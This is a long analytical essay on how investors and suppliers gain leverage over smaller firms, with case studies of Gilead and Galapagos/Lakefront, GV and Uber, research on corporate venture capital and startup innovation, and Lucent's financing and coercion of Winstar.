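On March 23, 2026, Gilead announced that it would buy Ouro Medicines, an American startup, for $1.675 billion plus up to $500 million in later payments. Ouro's main drug, gamgertamig, directs immune cells to destroy the cells that make harmful antibodies in some autoimmune diseases. Galapagos (2026) reported that it was in advanced talks to pay half the price and develop the drug with Gilead. Galapagos had built a relationship with Ouro over the previous year, so Gilead did not simply choose the drug for it. But the headline of *Gilead seeks to put Galapagos' cash to work* (2026), in the trade publication BioCentury, presented Gilead as taking the initiative, and the article described Galapagos as Gilead's "long-troubled partner".

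Because Gilead is a large shareholder, Galapagos first had to apply its procedures for related-party transactions to the deal. The companies announced a binding agreement on March 31. Galapagos became Lakefront Biotherapeutics on May 8, and Gilead (2026) announced on June 4 that the purchase of Ouro was complete.

The final terms divide the work by stage. Lakefront runs and pays for the early and middle trials, following research plans and budgets that it agrees with Gilead. Gilead leads the last trials before approval, and the two companies split the cost of those trials equally. Gilead will sell the drug everywhere except Greater China, where the Chinese company Keymed Biosciences holds the rights, and will pay Lakefront a royalty of 20% to 23%. Keymed is also due a royalty of 7% to 14%, and Lakefront must cover half of it. For example, if sales reached $1 billion and the average rates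 were 21% for Lakefront and 10% for Keymed, Lakefront would receive $210 million and pay $50 million.

These terms are much better for Lakefront than the original options. If it had bought Ouro alone under the 2019 agreement, it would have paid the full $1.675 billion, and Gilead could have waited for the Phase II results before taking the rights outside Europe for $150 million. Instead, Gilead paid half the price at the start and will lose its half if the drug fails. In exchange, Lakefront cannot sell gamgertamig in Europe, the one market that the 2019 agreement had reserved for it.

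Gilead also agreed to exempt $500 million of Lakefront's cash from the 2019 agreement. Lakefront can use this money, and anything it earns from it, to buy or develop drugs without giving Gilead an option to license them. In the earlier example, $500 million would pay for exactly one drug and its trial. Lakefront had €2.24 billion at the end of June, according to its half-year report (Lakefront Biotherapeutics, 2026), so the exemption covers about a fifth of its money. Drugs it buys with the rest remain subject to the 2019 options unless Gilead agrees to other terms, as it did for gamgertamig.

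Lakefront can return up to $150 million of the exempt money to shareholders through buybacks, dividends or other means. This limit suggests that Gilead had influence over such payments through the collaboration agreement as well as through its votes. Lakefront announced a €50 million buyback in June, equal to about 2% of its cash. Lakefront Biotherapeutics' *Galapagos Reports First Quarter 2026 Financial Results and Provides Business Update* (2026) notes that buybacks depend on the company's distributable reserves, so Gilead's consent is not the only limit.

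The deal also gave Gilead new options. Lakefront licensed three of Ouro's early research programmes, and once one of them has been shown to work in patients, Gilead can pay $75 million for half the profits. If a programme were then worth $600 million, Gilead would pay $75 million for a share worth $300 million. But these programmes are at a very early stage, so Lakefront has not had to pay the price of a proven drug for them.

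At the end of June 2026, the stock market valued Lakefront at about €1.7 billion, still well below its cash, so investors did not seem to think the exemption had solved the problem. They may have doubted Lakefront's choice of drugs as much as its freedom to choose them, and they knew that developing gamgertamig would use up some of that cash.

### How much was Gilead's doing?

Drug failures and the company's own decisions explain much of the decline. Filgotinib's trouble with American regulators had nothing to do with the options. Galapagos chose to move into cell therapy, and Gosebruch blamed its retreat from the field on competition, complicated supply chains and the difficulty of treating patients this way. GLPG3667, its remaining drug from before the Ouro deal, missed its main goal in lupus, though management reported in Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* that the drug had succeeded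 in a trial for dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of the skin and muscles.

Galapagos also gave up a drug that other investors wanted. In April 2025, it transferred an early immunology drug to a new company, now called Coultreon, which raised $125 million a year later. Lakefront owns 29% of Coultreon but no longer controls the drug.

Gilead also lost money, because the shares it bought for €140.59 each in 2019 had fallen 81% to €26.22 by June 2026. Its options were worth very little if Galapagos had no good drugs, so it had no reason to want the company to fail.

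Gilead's money also let Galapagos survive so many failures. At the end of 2025, Galapagos still had €3.0 billion, equal to two thirds of what Gilead had paid in 2019 (Galapagos, 2026). Without that money, a company would probably have had to sell itself or close after its first few failures. Unlike ALZA, which gave up control when it was almost out of cash, Galapagos was rich throughout. But it had raised the money by selling rights to its future drugs, so it was not free to choose what to buy.

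Gilead was willing to change the agreement. It accepted the planned split in January 2025, gave up its rights to the cell therapies that July, and exempted the $500 million in 2026. Gosebruch said in late 2025 that Gilead was "very open" to renegotiating. With each change, Galapagos got terms it could use, and Gilead got either royalties or Galapagos's agreement to pay half the cost of a drug Gilead wanted. But Galapagos needed Gilead's consent every time, and more than a year passed between the announcement of the split and the agreement that freed some of Galapagos's cash.

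Galapagos (2025) called its relationship with Gilead a possible "strategic advantage" in finding deals, and Lakefront's chairman, Gino Santini, used the same phrase in 2026. This is partly true, because Gilead can run large trials and sell drugs worldwide, which a company with 196 employees would struggle to do alone. But Gosebruch added in 2026 that the advantage would be greatest if Lakefront kept looking at drugs that fit Gilead's business. Gilead can make such a purchase affordable by sharing the price, as it did with Ouro. Outside the exempt $500 million, Lakefront therefore has a strong reason to choose drugs Gilead wants, even though Gilead cannot order it to.

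## Startups funded by corporate venture capital

A corporation that buys shares in a possible rival has mixed interests, unlike Gilead, which had no reason to want Galapagos to fail. If the startup succeeds, the shares become more valuable, but the corporation's own business may suffer. Google ended up in this position with the ride-hailing company Uber.

### Google and Uber

In 2013, Google's venture capital arm, now called GV, led a $258 million investment in Uber, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Legal Chief Steps Down From Uber Board* (2016). The amount GV itself invested is uncertain, since Business Insider's *With increasing 'overlap' between in self-driving car efforts* gives a reported figure of $300 million, more than the whole round. 9to5Google put the stake at less than 10% of Uber. The investment came with a board seat for David Drummond, a senior Google executive. Google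 and Uber also worked together, for instance by letting people call an Uber car through Google Maps.

Google had been developing self-driving cars since 2009, four years before it invested in Uber. Uber later opened a technology centre in Pittsburgh, hired leading robotics researchers, and began making its own maps to depend less on Google's. In 2015, Bloomberg reported that Google was working on a ride-hailing service with self-driving cars. The next year, Uber bought Otto, a self-driving truck company. Otto co-founder Anthony Levandowski had been a pioneer of Google's car project, as Benzinga's *Alphabet Exec Steps Down From Uber's Board, Cites Conflict Of Interest* noted.

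By then, Uber had stopped Drummond from attending board meetings. *Alphabet Executive Resigns from Uber's Board Amid Growing Rivalry* (Kokalitcheva, 2016) attributes this to anonymous sources quoted by The Information, and 9to5Google adds that he had been excluded for about a year. Uber also limited what it told GV's head, David Krane, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Clash of ride-hailing titans*. Drummond confirmed in August 2016 that he had left the board "given the overlap between the two companies", but GV kept its Uber shares.

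In February 2017, Waymo, the company that Google's parent Alphabet had created from the car project, sued Uber for stealing trade secrets. It alleged that Levandowski had downloaded thousands of confidential files before he left. Uber settled a year later, during the trial, by giving Waymo about 0.34% of its shares, then worth roughly $245 million, and promising not to use Waymo's confidential technology in its vehicles.

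The board seat mainly gave Drummond, a competitor's executive, access to Uber's plans, and Uber responded by excluding him from board discussions. The seat did not cause this dispute, which was over the investor's own secrets, which Waymo claimed had left with an employee. It did not create the rivalry either, since both companies had their own reasons to want self-driving cars. There is no public evidence that Drummond passed on what he had learned or tried to block Uber's research, and Uber went ahead with its cars, its maps and the purchase of Otto. But Uber had raised billions of dollars from other investors, so it could risk offending Google more easily than most startups could.

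### When startups accept a possible rival's money

Most deals of this kind are much smaller. *Dancing with the Giants* (Wang 2024) estimates that GV's 120 minority investments in 2021 averaged $15 million. Corporate investors took part in about a fifth of venture-funded deals that year.

*Swimming with Sharks* (Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt, 2008) examines when startups take corporate venture capital. It covers 701 US startups in medical products, biotechnology, communications, electronics and software that first raised venture funding between 1979 and 1995. The researchers followed them until 2003, through 4,077 funding rounds, in which startups sell shares to investors. The average startup had four or five rounds, each raising about $4 million.

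A corporation invested in about one round in five. Fifty-five percent of the startups took corporate money at some point, but only 2% took it in every round. Independent venture capitalists, who invest mainly for financial returns, took part in 84% of the rounds that included a corporation.

The table shows the researchers' estimates of how a one-standard-deviation increase in each of several factors changed the probability that a round would include a corporation. For a factor that follows a bell curve, a one-standard-deviation increase is the difference between an average startup and one that ranks above about 84% of the others.

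| Factor | Change in probability of a corporate investor |
|---|---|
| Amount of money the startup was raising | +10% |
| Industry's need for factories and equipment | +4% |
| Later funding round | +4% |
| Strength of trade secrets in the industry | +2% |
| Strength of patents in the industry | No clear effect |
| Industry's need for marketing | No clear effect |

The need for money therefore mattered most. The need for factories also mattered, probably because they are expensive and slow to build. Startups can often get marketing help through an ordinary contract. One founder told the researchers that she had let a large corporation resell her product but refused to let it invest or join the board.

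The result for later rounds suggests that startups protect themselves by waiting. A young startup may still be deciding what to build, and a large investor can easily influence that decision. An older one usually has a working product and a settled strategy, so it is harder to copy or redirect. One venture capitalist warned that a startup that takes corporate money too early "becomes a development arm for the corporation". Waiting also seemed to matter more for startups that were raising a lot of money. But corporations also have reason to prefer later rounds, because by then they can see whether the technology works, so the pattern may reflect their caution as much as the founders'.

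Trade secret law lets a company sue anyone who obtains its confidential information improperly, as Waymo did. Katila and colleagues measured the law's strength with a 1994 survey that asked research managers what share of their industry's product inventions the law protected effectively. The answers ranged from about 34% in electronic components to 62% in metalworking machinery. The survey covers whole industries, so it cannot show whether a particular startup kept its secrets well.

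The researchers had expected patents to help as well. A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, but it also publishes the details, and a small company may not be able to afford a lawsuit. Founders may also feel safer with strong patents while corporations prefer startups whose technology they can use freely, in which case the two preferences could cancel out.

Legal protection may matter more when the investor is a direct competitor. Gary Dushnitsky and Myles Shaver (2009) pointed out that a corporation will not invest in an invention it has not seen, but a founder may be afraid to show it to a company that could copy it. They found that startups were less likely to get money from corporations in their own industry when legal protection was weak, and more likely when it was strong. An average across all corporate investors, like the one in the table, could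 hide this difference. Colombo and Shafi (2016), in *Swimming with sharks in Europe*, studied the same problem in European startups.

### Protection from independent investors

A startup's existing investors may also make it safer to take a corporation's money. If a corporation copied the product of a startup backed by Sequoia Capital, a leading venture capital firm, Sequoia might leave the corporation out of future deals and warn other investors about it. A startup without such a backer has little to threaten the corporation with. The founder of Infoflows, a small firm whose partnership with the image company Corbis went wrong, complained that "they tried to crush a little company".

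Hallen and colleagues tested this idea on almost the same sample of startups. They scored each venture capital firm by how many others it had invested alongside, giving more weight to partners that were well connected themselves. Under average conditions, having well-connected rather than poorly connected venture capitalists raised the expected number of corporate investors in the next round by 9%. The increase was 58% for startups at the earliest stage and 99% in industries where trade secrets gave the least protection. The average round had only 0.29 corporate investors, so these increases are from a small base.

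Well-connected backers also made deals between startups and corporations in the same industry more likely, which fits the idea that these backers protect startups where copying is most tempting. But they had no clear effect on deals with corporations that spent heavily on research, even though those corporations may be the most capable of copying.

Another explanation is that corporations simply take Sequoia's backing as a sign that a startup is good. Hallen and colleagues argue that such an endorsement should help startups with other protections at least as much as those without, but they found that startups with other protections benefited less. This does not fully rule out the explanation, because an endorsement probably helps very young startups most, when investors have little else to go on.

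Hallen and colleagues found that when a startup had a venture capitalist nearby, having well-connected investors reduced its expected number of corporate investors by 34%. They had expected nearby venture capitalists to know the startup well and introduce it to suitable corporations. Interviews suggested this happened because many venture capitalists distrusted corporations, and those who met founders frequently could talk them out of taking corporate money. Neurex, a Californian drug company with a well-connected investor nearby, raised money only from venture capitalists until it went public in 1993. Vivid Semiconductor, an Arizona company whose equally prominent investors were in California, later accepted money from Amkor Electronics.

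Independent investors may therefore protect a startup by discouraging a corporation from behaving badly or by persuading the founders to avoid that corporation. But these studies observed only whether a corporation invested. They show which conditions made founders and corporations willing to sign, but they cannot show how well the startups were protected because they did not follow what the corporation did afterwards.

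### What happens to innovation afterwards

Corporations tend to choose startups that are already strong, which makes it hard to measure the effect of their money. Suppose a corporation invests in a startup that files four patents a year, and the startup then files five. Most startups in the industry file two, so comparing it with them would suggest that the corporation helped a lot. But if a similar startup without corporate money went from four to six over the same period, the investment may have reduced the first startup's filings by one patent a year.

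In *Who Takes You to the Dance?*, Pahnke, Katila and Eisenhardt (2015) studied all 198 US startups founded between 1986 and 2003 to develop devices for minimally invasive surgery, which doctors perform through very small cuts. They counted patents and the devices that regulators approved for sale up to 2007. To study corporate investment, they compared the startups in 66 pairs with similar locations, founding years and patent records. Only one startup in each pair had a corporate investor.

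Even within these pairs, the startups that corporations chose were patenting about 2.3 times as much as the others before the investment, once the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and funding. After the investment, neither their patents nor their approved products clearly changed compared with the other startups. When the researchers also matched the pairs on the quality of the founders and the technology, patenting fell significantly. Money from independent venture capitalists, by contrast, led to more approved products.

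After the investment, startups with a corporate investor from their own industry filed about 63% fewer patents than they would have if they had followed the trend of startups with a corporate investor from an unrelated industry. This estimate is based on only 143 yearly observations. It is the result that most resembles a rival holding a startup back, but there was no similar difference in approved products.

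The interviews gave more evidence of bureaucracy than of sabotage. One founder described a corporate partner as "slow as molasses" because every use of its resources needed approval. Another found that the corporation's engineers felt threatened and wanted to argue about the technology. Corporate investors also kept their distance to avoid scaring founders, which may have made them less dangerous but also made it harder for them to see what help a startup needed.

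Other research is more favourable. Wang's review of earlier work cites a 2014 study by Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian, which found that startups with corporate backing were more innovative after they listed on the stock market. A 2017 study by Kim and Park found that early corporate money increased innovation but made a listing less likely, while Liu (2024) found increases in both. Most of this research also relied on matching similar startups, which can't rule out that corporations noticed strengths the researchers couldn't measure.

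The largest recent study, however, found that startups filed fewer patents after a corporation invested than similar startups with independent venture capital did. The fall was largest when the corporation came from a highly digital industry. In *Corporate venture capital and start-up innovation in the digital age*, an OECD working paper, Berger, Calligaris and colleagues (2026) linked 240 corporate investment programmes in Europe and North America to more than 44,000 startups worldwide.

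But other inventors cited the startups' patents more often, including those filed before the investment. The corporation could not have changed those earlier inventions, so some of the increase probably came from the attention its investment attracted. The OECD's summary suggests two explanations for the fall in patenting. Startups may have adapted their research to the corporation's products and given up more independent ideas, or corporations may have become more interested in financial returns and backed fewer but better inventions.

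### Early and late investment

Wang tried to solve the selection problem by using changes in corporations' wealth that were unrelated to the startups. Most corporations pay for these investments from their own cash. A company that makes both jet engines and software may therefore invest more in software startups when it has a good year for engines, even though those startups are no better than before. Wang combined these windfalls with a prediction of which startups each corporation was likely to choose. The data cover 62,065 startups and 1,941 corporate investment funds between 1982 and 2023.

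On average, corporate money made startups less likely to fail and more likely to list on the stock market. The benefits were weaker when the corporation was among the most active investors in the startup's industry. But startups that had not yet reached their first major funding round, known as Series A, became more likely to fail and less likely to list.

Wang also sorted patents by whether they were related to the corporation's markets, and by whether they seemed likely to replace existing technology or add to it. After an early corporate investment, startups filed fewer patents that could replace technology in the corporation's own markets. Filings in the other groups did not fall significantly. After a late investment, startups filed more patents in fields unrelated to the corporation's business.

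The sizes of these effects are not credible, though. Wang estimates that raising the chance of an early corporate investment by one percentage point raises the chance of failure by almost eleven, so going from no chance of an investment to certainty would raise the chance of failure by more than 1,000 percentage points, which is impossible. The predictions also depend on startups' past patents and funding, which may affect their success in other ways, although Wang controls for many of these. The difference between early and late investment is therefore more useful than the exact figures.

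### Do fewer patents mean less control?

A fall in patenting is weak evidence that a startup has lost control of its research. The startup may have decided to finish a product instead of inventing another, or it may be keeping inventions secret to protect them from a corporate investor. A corporation could also take over a startup's research without reducing its patenting, by getting it to work on different problems.

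An approved product shows that a company finished developing it, but not who chose to develop it. Stock market listings and acquisitions are better evidence of ownership. A startup that lists usually remains a separate company, while one that is acquired has a new owner. But founders may sell by choice, and the buyer is seldom the corporation that invested. In Wang's data, that corporation later bought the startup in only about 3% of cases.

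Wang's patent categories come closest to measuring control over research. Patents fell only where they threatened the corporation's business, whereas they should have fallen in every field if corporate investors were merely slow and unhelpful. This does not prove that the corporation gave orders, because the founders may have changed direction willingly. A startup with access to a large company's customers has a good reason to make products compatible with that company's, much as Lakefront has a reason to choose drugs that Gilead wants. Wang could not observe what the founders would have preferred.

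None of these measures covers how a startup spends its money or whether it can work with the corporation's competitors. Researchers would need contracts, board minutes or interviews with both sides to find out, and startups rarely make their contracts or minutes public.

### Defences and their costs

Waiting to take corporate money has the best evidence behind it, because the evidence covers both startups' choices and their later outcomes. Startups in later rounds are more likely to accept corporate money, and Wang's results suggest they are also more likely to benefit from it. But a startup can wait only if someone else pays for its early work, as public shareholders did for ImmuLogic.

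Independent investors can provide that early money, and they may remain useful after a corporation joins. Among the surgical-device startups, those with both independent and corporate investors produced more patents, which Pahnke and colleagues suggest may reflect checks and balances between the two kinds of investor. Other investors can also limit a corporation's contractual rights because, as Wang notes, investors in the same deal share certain rights and generally need a majority to use them. Corporations are more likely than other investors to be the only investor in a deal, and when they are, they pay about 5% more than other investors in the same startup at the same stage. A high offer from a corporation that wants to invest alone is therefore a reason for a founder to ask what else the corporation expects to get.

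Those rights can affect who eventually owns the startup. Wang cites a 2021 survey in which about half of corporate venture managers required notice of any takeover bid for a startup. Another 12% wanted a right of first refusal, which let them buy the startup on the terms another bidder had offered. A competitor of the corporation might not bid at all if it had to spend months studying the startup, knowing that the corporation could then buy it for the same price. Startups with other funding offers can often refuse such terms. One corporate investor told Katila and colleagues that his firm asked for no exclusivity and no unusual rights over takeovers or information, because this put founders at ease.

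Secrecy is harder to judge because no study here measured whether it prevented copying, although startups took more corporate money in industries where trade secrets worked well. A startup also has to reveal something to attract an investor.

A startup can continue to limit what a corporate investor learns after the investment. One software founder wanted corporate investors to be advisers or observers "so you can still have closed board meetings". Uber did this more awkwardly, by excluding a director who already had a seat. US competition law also restricts people from serving on the boards of competing companies, and Wang reports that the Department of Justice has recently enforced this rule more strictly. But most corporate venture managers in the 2021 survey wanted either a board seat or the right to observe meetings, so an investor without a seat may still attend.

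A corporation may value what it learns from a startup even if its shares in that startup become worthless. *From Failure to Innovation* (Zhang, 2025) found that corporations later used knowledge from startups that had failed, particularly in fields where the corporations had no patents of their own. Much of this knowledge was in published patents, so using it was not necessarily theft, but the corporation could still gain from a failure in which the founders lost their company. The evidence that limiting what a corporate investor learns helps startups comes from interviews and the Uber case. Such limits also have a drawback, because an investor that knows little about a startup's problems can do little to solve them.

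## Winstar and Lucent: a supplier that lent its customer the money

Between 1998 and 2001, the equipment maker Lucent Technologies lent well over $1 billion to Winstar, a much smaller American telephone company, largely to pay for a network built with Lucent's equipment. Lucent then threatened to stop lending unless Winstar bought equipment and software it did not need. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001. The lawsuit that followed left an unusually detailed record of supplier finance, which chip and cloud companies now offer to AI labs.

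The main account is Judge Sloviter's (2009) opinion for the appeals court, *In re Winstar Communications*. It relies on the findings in *Shubert v. Lucent Technologies Inc.* by the trial judge, Rosenthal (2005), who heard 39 witnesses over 21 days. By the appeal, the two sides agreed on the relevant facts but disagreed about their legal effect.

### The agreements of 1998

Winstar connected office buildings to its network by radio, with rooftop antennas. It wanted to build a global network, and Lucent wanted a large customer. In October 1998 they signed two linked agreements, which they called a "strategic partnership".

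The credit agreement let Winstar borrow up to $2 billion, in instalments of $500 million according to Next TV's *WinStar, Lucent Ink $2B Expansion*. In return, Lucent received a lien on almost all of Winstar's assets, which gave it a claim on them if Winstar did not repay. Under the supply agreement, Lucent would build the whole network over five years. Where its own equipment was not good enough, Lucent had to lend Winstar the money to buy from another supplier.

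Sloviter writes that Winstar had to buy 65% of its equipment and services from Lucent in the first year and 70% after that, or pay surcharges of up to $3 million a year. The contract itself, Winstar and Lucent's *Supply Agreement* (1998), applied these percentages to the money Winstar borrowed and expressly allowed Winstar to use other suppliers. The surcharges were also small. If Winstar had borrowed $400 million in the second year and spent 28% of it ($112 million) on other companies' products, it would have owed $1.8 million, because the surcharge began at 25% and rose by $6,000 for every hundredth of a percentage point. Rosenthal found no evidence that Lucent ever imposed a surcharge, even though Winstar bought far more from other suppliers than the contract allowed.

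On paper, Winstar could also cancel an order for standard products without charge until 30 days before delivery, and its chief executive, William Rouhana, said it had the final say over the network's design. The purchase requirement therefore explains little about how Lucent came to dominate Winstar.

### How the next payment became a threat

Lucent did not yet have the skills to build the network, so from January 1999 it hired Winstar's own subsidiary, Winstar Wireless, to do much of the work. Winstar paid Lucent for this work with money it had borrowed from Lucent, and Lucent passed the money on to Wireless. By October 2000, Lucent had paid Wireless about $325 million.

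The contract required Lucent to order each job in writing beforehand. The companies soon dropped this step, and Wireless did the work first and billed for it later. By the time Winstar requested each loan payment, it had already spent the money, and Lucent could cite the missing order as a reason to refuse. This was a hold-up problem like the one between Hart's power plant and coal mine, except that it recurred every three months.

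Lucent first threatened to stop these payments in June 1999, for ordinary business reasons. Accounting rules did not let it count the work as revenue, and it hoped to sell Winstar's loans to banks, which disliked lending for services. Lucent agreed to continue after Winstar warned that stopping would hurt its reported earnings.

In September 2000, Lucent used the same threat to increase its sales. Winstar had asked for $65.5 million for work that Wireless had already done. Lucent's sales staff needed more revenue before the quarter ended on September 30 and were trying to sell Winstar $110 million to $115 million of products. They knew that Winstar's managers were "vehement that they are out of money". David Ackerman, a Winstar executive, wrote to his president, "There is not much I can give them that we really need".

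On September 21, Lucent told Winstar that it would not pay the $65.5 million. Winstar's president, Nathan Kantor, replied that this would affect Winstar's ability to help Lucent that quarter. Six days later, Lucent agreed to pay if Winstar would negotiate a new agreement giving Lucent complete control of this kind of work. On September 29, Winstar also agreed to buy $135 million of software, less than nine days after Lucent had proposed a $25 million software deal. Winstar agreed to pay the full list price, though its contract entitled it to a discount, and less than $20 million of the software was of any value to Winstar. Its purchases from Lucent that quarter came to about $212 million.

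Lucent helped Winstar pay for the software by promising it credits, and Lucent employees postdated the paperwork so that the credits would not reduce the revenue from the sale. The sale provided 26% of Lucent's profit for the quarter before Lucent investigated and reversed the entry. The SEC included the sale in a case against Lucent over $1.1 billion of accounting fraud, and Lucent settled the case.

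September's purchases were part of a pattern in which Winstar bought, on average, eight times as much Lucent equipment in the last month of a quarter as in other months. Sometimes it paid for goods that never left Lucent's warehouse. By March 2001, Winstar had about $256 million of unused Lucent equipment in storage, equal to more than a third of its non-software purchases from Lucent in the previous two calendar years.

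A bank would have had little reason to encourage these purchases, because they made Winstar less able to repay its loans. Lucent also wanted to be repaid, but its sales staff needed revenue by the end of each quarter. The two aims sometimes conflicted. Lucent's loan agreement capped Winstar's annual spending on its network, but Lucent arranged for Winstar to pay for the software in 2001 so that the purchase would not add to Winstar's capital spending in 2000.

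Rosenthal concluded that the partnership "quickly degenerated" into one in which Lucent "bullied and threatened the smaller" company. He found that Lucent controlled many of Winstar's decisions about building the network and treated Winstar as a captive buyer. He based these findings on loans, unpaid bills and purchases, not on Lucent having any votes or board seats at Winstar.

### The Siemens loan

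Winstar had tried to reduce its dependence on Lucent. By May 2000, it had raised almost $1 billion by selling shares and $1.6 billion by selling bonds, and had arranged to borrow $1.15 billion from a group of banks. That month it repaid the $1.2 billion it owed under the first credit agreement, and Lucent gave up its lien.

On the same day, Winstar and Lucent signed a new *Credit Agreement* (2000), which let Winstar owe Lucent up to $1 billion at a time and borrow until the end of 2004. Lucent no longer had a claim on most of Winstar's assets but gained two important rights. If Winstar borrowed more from the banks, it had to use the extra money to repay Lucent. If Winstar owed Lucent more than $500 million, Lucent could use a "refinancing notice" to tell Winstar to replace the loans with money from elsewhere. The equipment Winstar bought under pressure from Lucent in September 2000 pushed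 its debt over that limit, which gave Lucent another way to pressure it.

In November 2000, Siemens, a competitor of Lucent, agreed to lend Winstar $200 million by joining the group of banks. Siemens placed no special conditions on how Winstar used the money, but Winstar's agreement with Lucent did. Winstar asked Lucent to let it keep the whole loan, or at least half.

Lucent refused. It demanded that Winstar borrow the full amount immediately and hand it over, help Lucent sell the rest of its loans, and open its own finances to inspection. Lucent also demanded that Winstar agree to a schedule for repaying the rest of its debt, though no repayments were due until 2005. When Winstar hesitated, Lucent suspended the talks about who would build the network. It then threatened to lend Winstar nothing more unless Winstar handed over all the Siemens money. Rosenthal found that carrying out this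 threat would have broken the credit agreement.

Winstar gave in. On December 7 it received the loan and paid Lucent $188.2 million. (Fees accounted for about $6 million of the difference, and a refund that Lucent owed Winstar for the rest.)

By mid-October, when Winstar owed it about $690 million, Lucent had drafted a refinancing notice but had not sent it. In an internal memo in November, Lucent's staff warned that Winstar would probably have to announce the notice publicly, which could scare away new investors. If Winstar could not replace the loans within 105 days, its interest rate could rise to as much as 21%. Rosenthal found that Lucent deliberately held the notice until Winstar had received the Siemens loan and, on the same day, another $270 million from private investors. Siemens and the investors therefore put in their money without knowing how much trouble Winstar was in. Lucent's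 staff may not have thought Winstar was doomed, though, since they wrote in the same memo that it would probably survive if the financial markets recovered within three to six months.

In March 2001, Winstar asked to borrow another $62 million for work by Wireless. Lucent refused, again because it had not ordered the work in writing. *Winstar bankruptcy, lawsuit detail ugly side of vendor financing* (Gregson, 2001) reports that Winstar then missed about $75 million of interest payments. It filed for bankruptcy on April 18 and sued Lucent for $10 billion. Gregson wrote that Winstar needed Lucent's money to pay back Lucent, among others. A Lucent spokesman told CNN Money that the suit was "absolutely frivolous" and that Winstar was the one in default (*Winstar files bankruptcy*, 2001).

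### Why outside money did not free Winstar

ImmuLogic and Repligen got good terms from their partners partly because they had money in the bank. Winstar raised far more than either but was spending it quickly. Its annual losses grew from $83 million in 1996 to $870 million in 2000, and its agreement with Lucent let it spend up to $1.3 billion a year on the network it was building. The billions it had raised did not last long, and it soon needed another payment from Lucent.

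The contracts also made new money less useful to Winstar. A bank loan would normally have given it an alternative to Lucent, but under the 2000 agreement any increase in the bank loan went to Lucent. Keeping the Siemens money would have broken Winstar's agreement with Lucent, which would also have put Winstar in default on the bank loan. The $188.2 million could have paid for about nine months of work by Wireless at the rate it was billing in early 2001.

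Winstar could have stopped borrowing from Lucent in May 2000, but it would probably have had to build its network more slowly. By the autumn it had fewer alternatives. An expert witness for Lucent cited Merrill Lynch figures showing that shares in young broadband companies fell by an average of 87% between early March and the end of 2000.

### Why the court called Lucent an insider

After Winstar went bankrupt, the court appointed a trustee, Christine Shubert, to collect money for its creditors. She tried to recover the $188.2 million under the law on preferences, which are payments that let one creditor of an insolvent company do better than the others. Suppose a company has $60 million and owes $100 million to each of three creditors. In bankruptcy, each would get $20 million. If the company pays all $60 million to one of them shortly beforehand, the other two get nothing, so the trustee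 can demand the money back and divide it equally among the three.

A trustee can normally recover only payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy, but the period is a year if the creditor is an "insider". Winstar paid Lucent 132 days before its bankruptcy.

The law's list of insiders includes a company's directors and officers, their relatives, and any "person in control" of the company. Lucent argued that an insider must manage the company from day to day, which it had never done. Rosenthal had ruled that Lucent controlled Winstar, and also that it was an insider of a kind not on the list. The appeals court relied on the second ruling. It agreed with Lucent that a "person in control" must have actual control or something very close to it. But the law says only that insiders "include" the people listed, so there can be others, and even some of those listed, such as a director's relatives,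 may have no control.

The court therefore held that a creditor can be an insider without controlling the company. The two must have a close relationship, and there must be some other sign that they were not dealing at arm's length, as independent businesses pursuing their own interests. Lucent met this test because it could force Winstar into deals that were against Winstar's interests. The law firm Davis Polk summarised this as an "ability to coerce" in *Important Third Circuit Decision* (2009).

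Lucent replied that it had only driven a hard bargain and used its contractual rights. The court compared Lucent with a bank in an earlier case, which had demanded a mortgage from a roofing company and could have shut the company down if it refused. The court in that case had decided that the bank was not an insider, because it was only trying to protect its loan. Lucent had gone further by making Winstar buy things it did not need. If Lucent had demanded the Siemens money but had not forced these purchases on Winstar, it might well have kept the money.

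Lucent also argued that the money had never belonged to Winstar, since it was bound to go to Lucent. The court rejected this argument because Siemens had not required Winstar to use the loan to repay Lucent.

### What Lucent had to give up

| Ruling | Result |
|---|---|
| The Siemens payment was a preference | Lucent had to return $188.2 million |
| Lucent wrongly refused to pay for Wireless's work in early 2001 | Lucent owed $62.1 million, or $55.8 million after deducting a sum the two sides agreed Winstar owed it |
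| Lucent had treated Winstar and its creditors unfairly | Lucent's claims on Winstar, roughly $900 million, ranked behind those of other creditors |

On the second ruling, the court held that the companies had changed their contract by ignoring its requirement for written orders for almost two years. The third ruling in practice cost Lucent less than the full $900 million. The trustee's lawyer told the appeals court that Lucent was unlikely to recover most of that money anyway, so the dispute was mainly about $21 million of debt secured on Winstar's assets. Rosenthal had also placed Lucent behind the investors who contributed $270 million in December 2000. The appeals court reversed that part because bankruptcy law does not allow a court to rank a lender behind shareholders.

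The rulings came too late to help Winstar as a company. It had sold almost all its assets to the telephone company IDT for $42.5 million in December 2001, four years before Rosenthal's judgment and seven years before the appeal. The money from Lucent went to Winstar's creditors. Earlier orders in the case had ruled out damages for the wider harm to Winstar's business.

The case may still have made other suppliers more careful. Stephen Rathkopf, a lawyer for Winstar's side, told CFO magazine that a supplier could become an insider if it forced a customer into deals mainly to increase the supplier's revenue. But the rule applies only in bankruptcy, so a supplier that expects its customer to survive has little reason to fear it.

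### How much was Lucent to blame?

Lucent argued that Winstar's managers had chosen to keep their main supplier happy, and that each company had won concessions from the other. Some of the evidence supports this. Lucent lent more for other companies' equipment than it had to, and it kept paying for Wireless's work partly because this helped Winstar's accounts. Winstar was able to seek a partnership with Siemens. Kantor's reply in September 2000 also suggests that Winstar had some bargaining power, because Lucent badly needed the sale. The appeals court accepted that these facts might mean Lucent did not have actual control, but found that Lucent dominated the relationship by December.

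Winstar's employees also took part in the deception. They signed false letters so that Lucent could record sales, knowing that Lucent would use the letters to mislead its auditors. Rosenthal described some of Winstar's conduct as "no less questionable than Lucent's". In October 2005, a court entered a final judgment against Ackerman on charges of aiding Lucent's fraud, according to the SEC's *Court Enters Final Judgment Against David Ackerman*. Rosenthal took the false letters as further evidence of Lucent's control, but Winstar's managers had their own reasons to go along, since they wanted the loans to continue and the network to grow.

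Winstar might have failed without pressure from Lucent. It had lost money every year, and Rosenthal accepted an expert's estimate that its debts exceeded its assets by about $1.6 billion on December 7, 2000. The unneeded Lucent equipment in its warehouses had cost about $244 million, or roughly 15% of that gap. Lucent's expert thought Winstar was still solvent, but Rosenthal found his forecasts unrealistic. In February 2001, a Winstar employee warned that the company would struggle to last until the end of March, when it expected about $60 million from Lucent. Lucent's refusal to pay probably affected the timing of Winstar's bankruptcy more than its likelihood.

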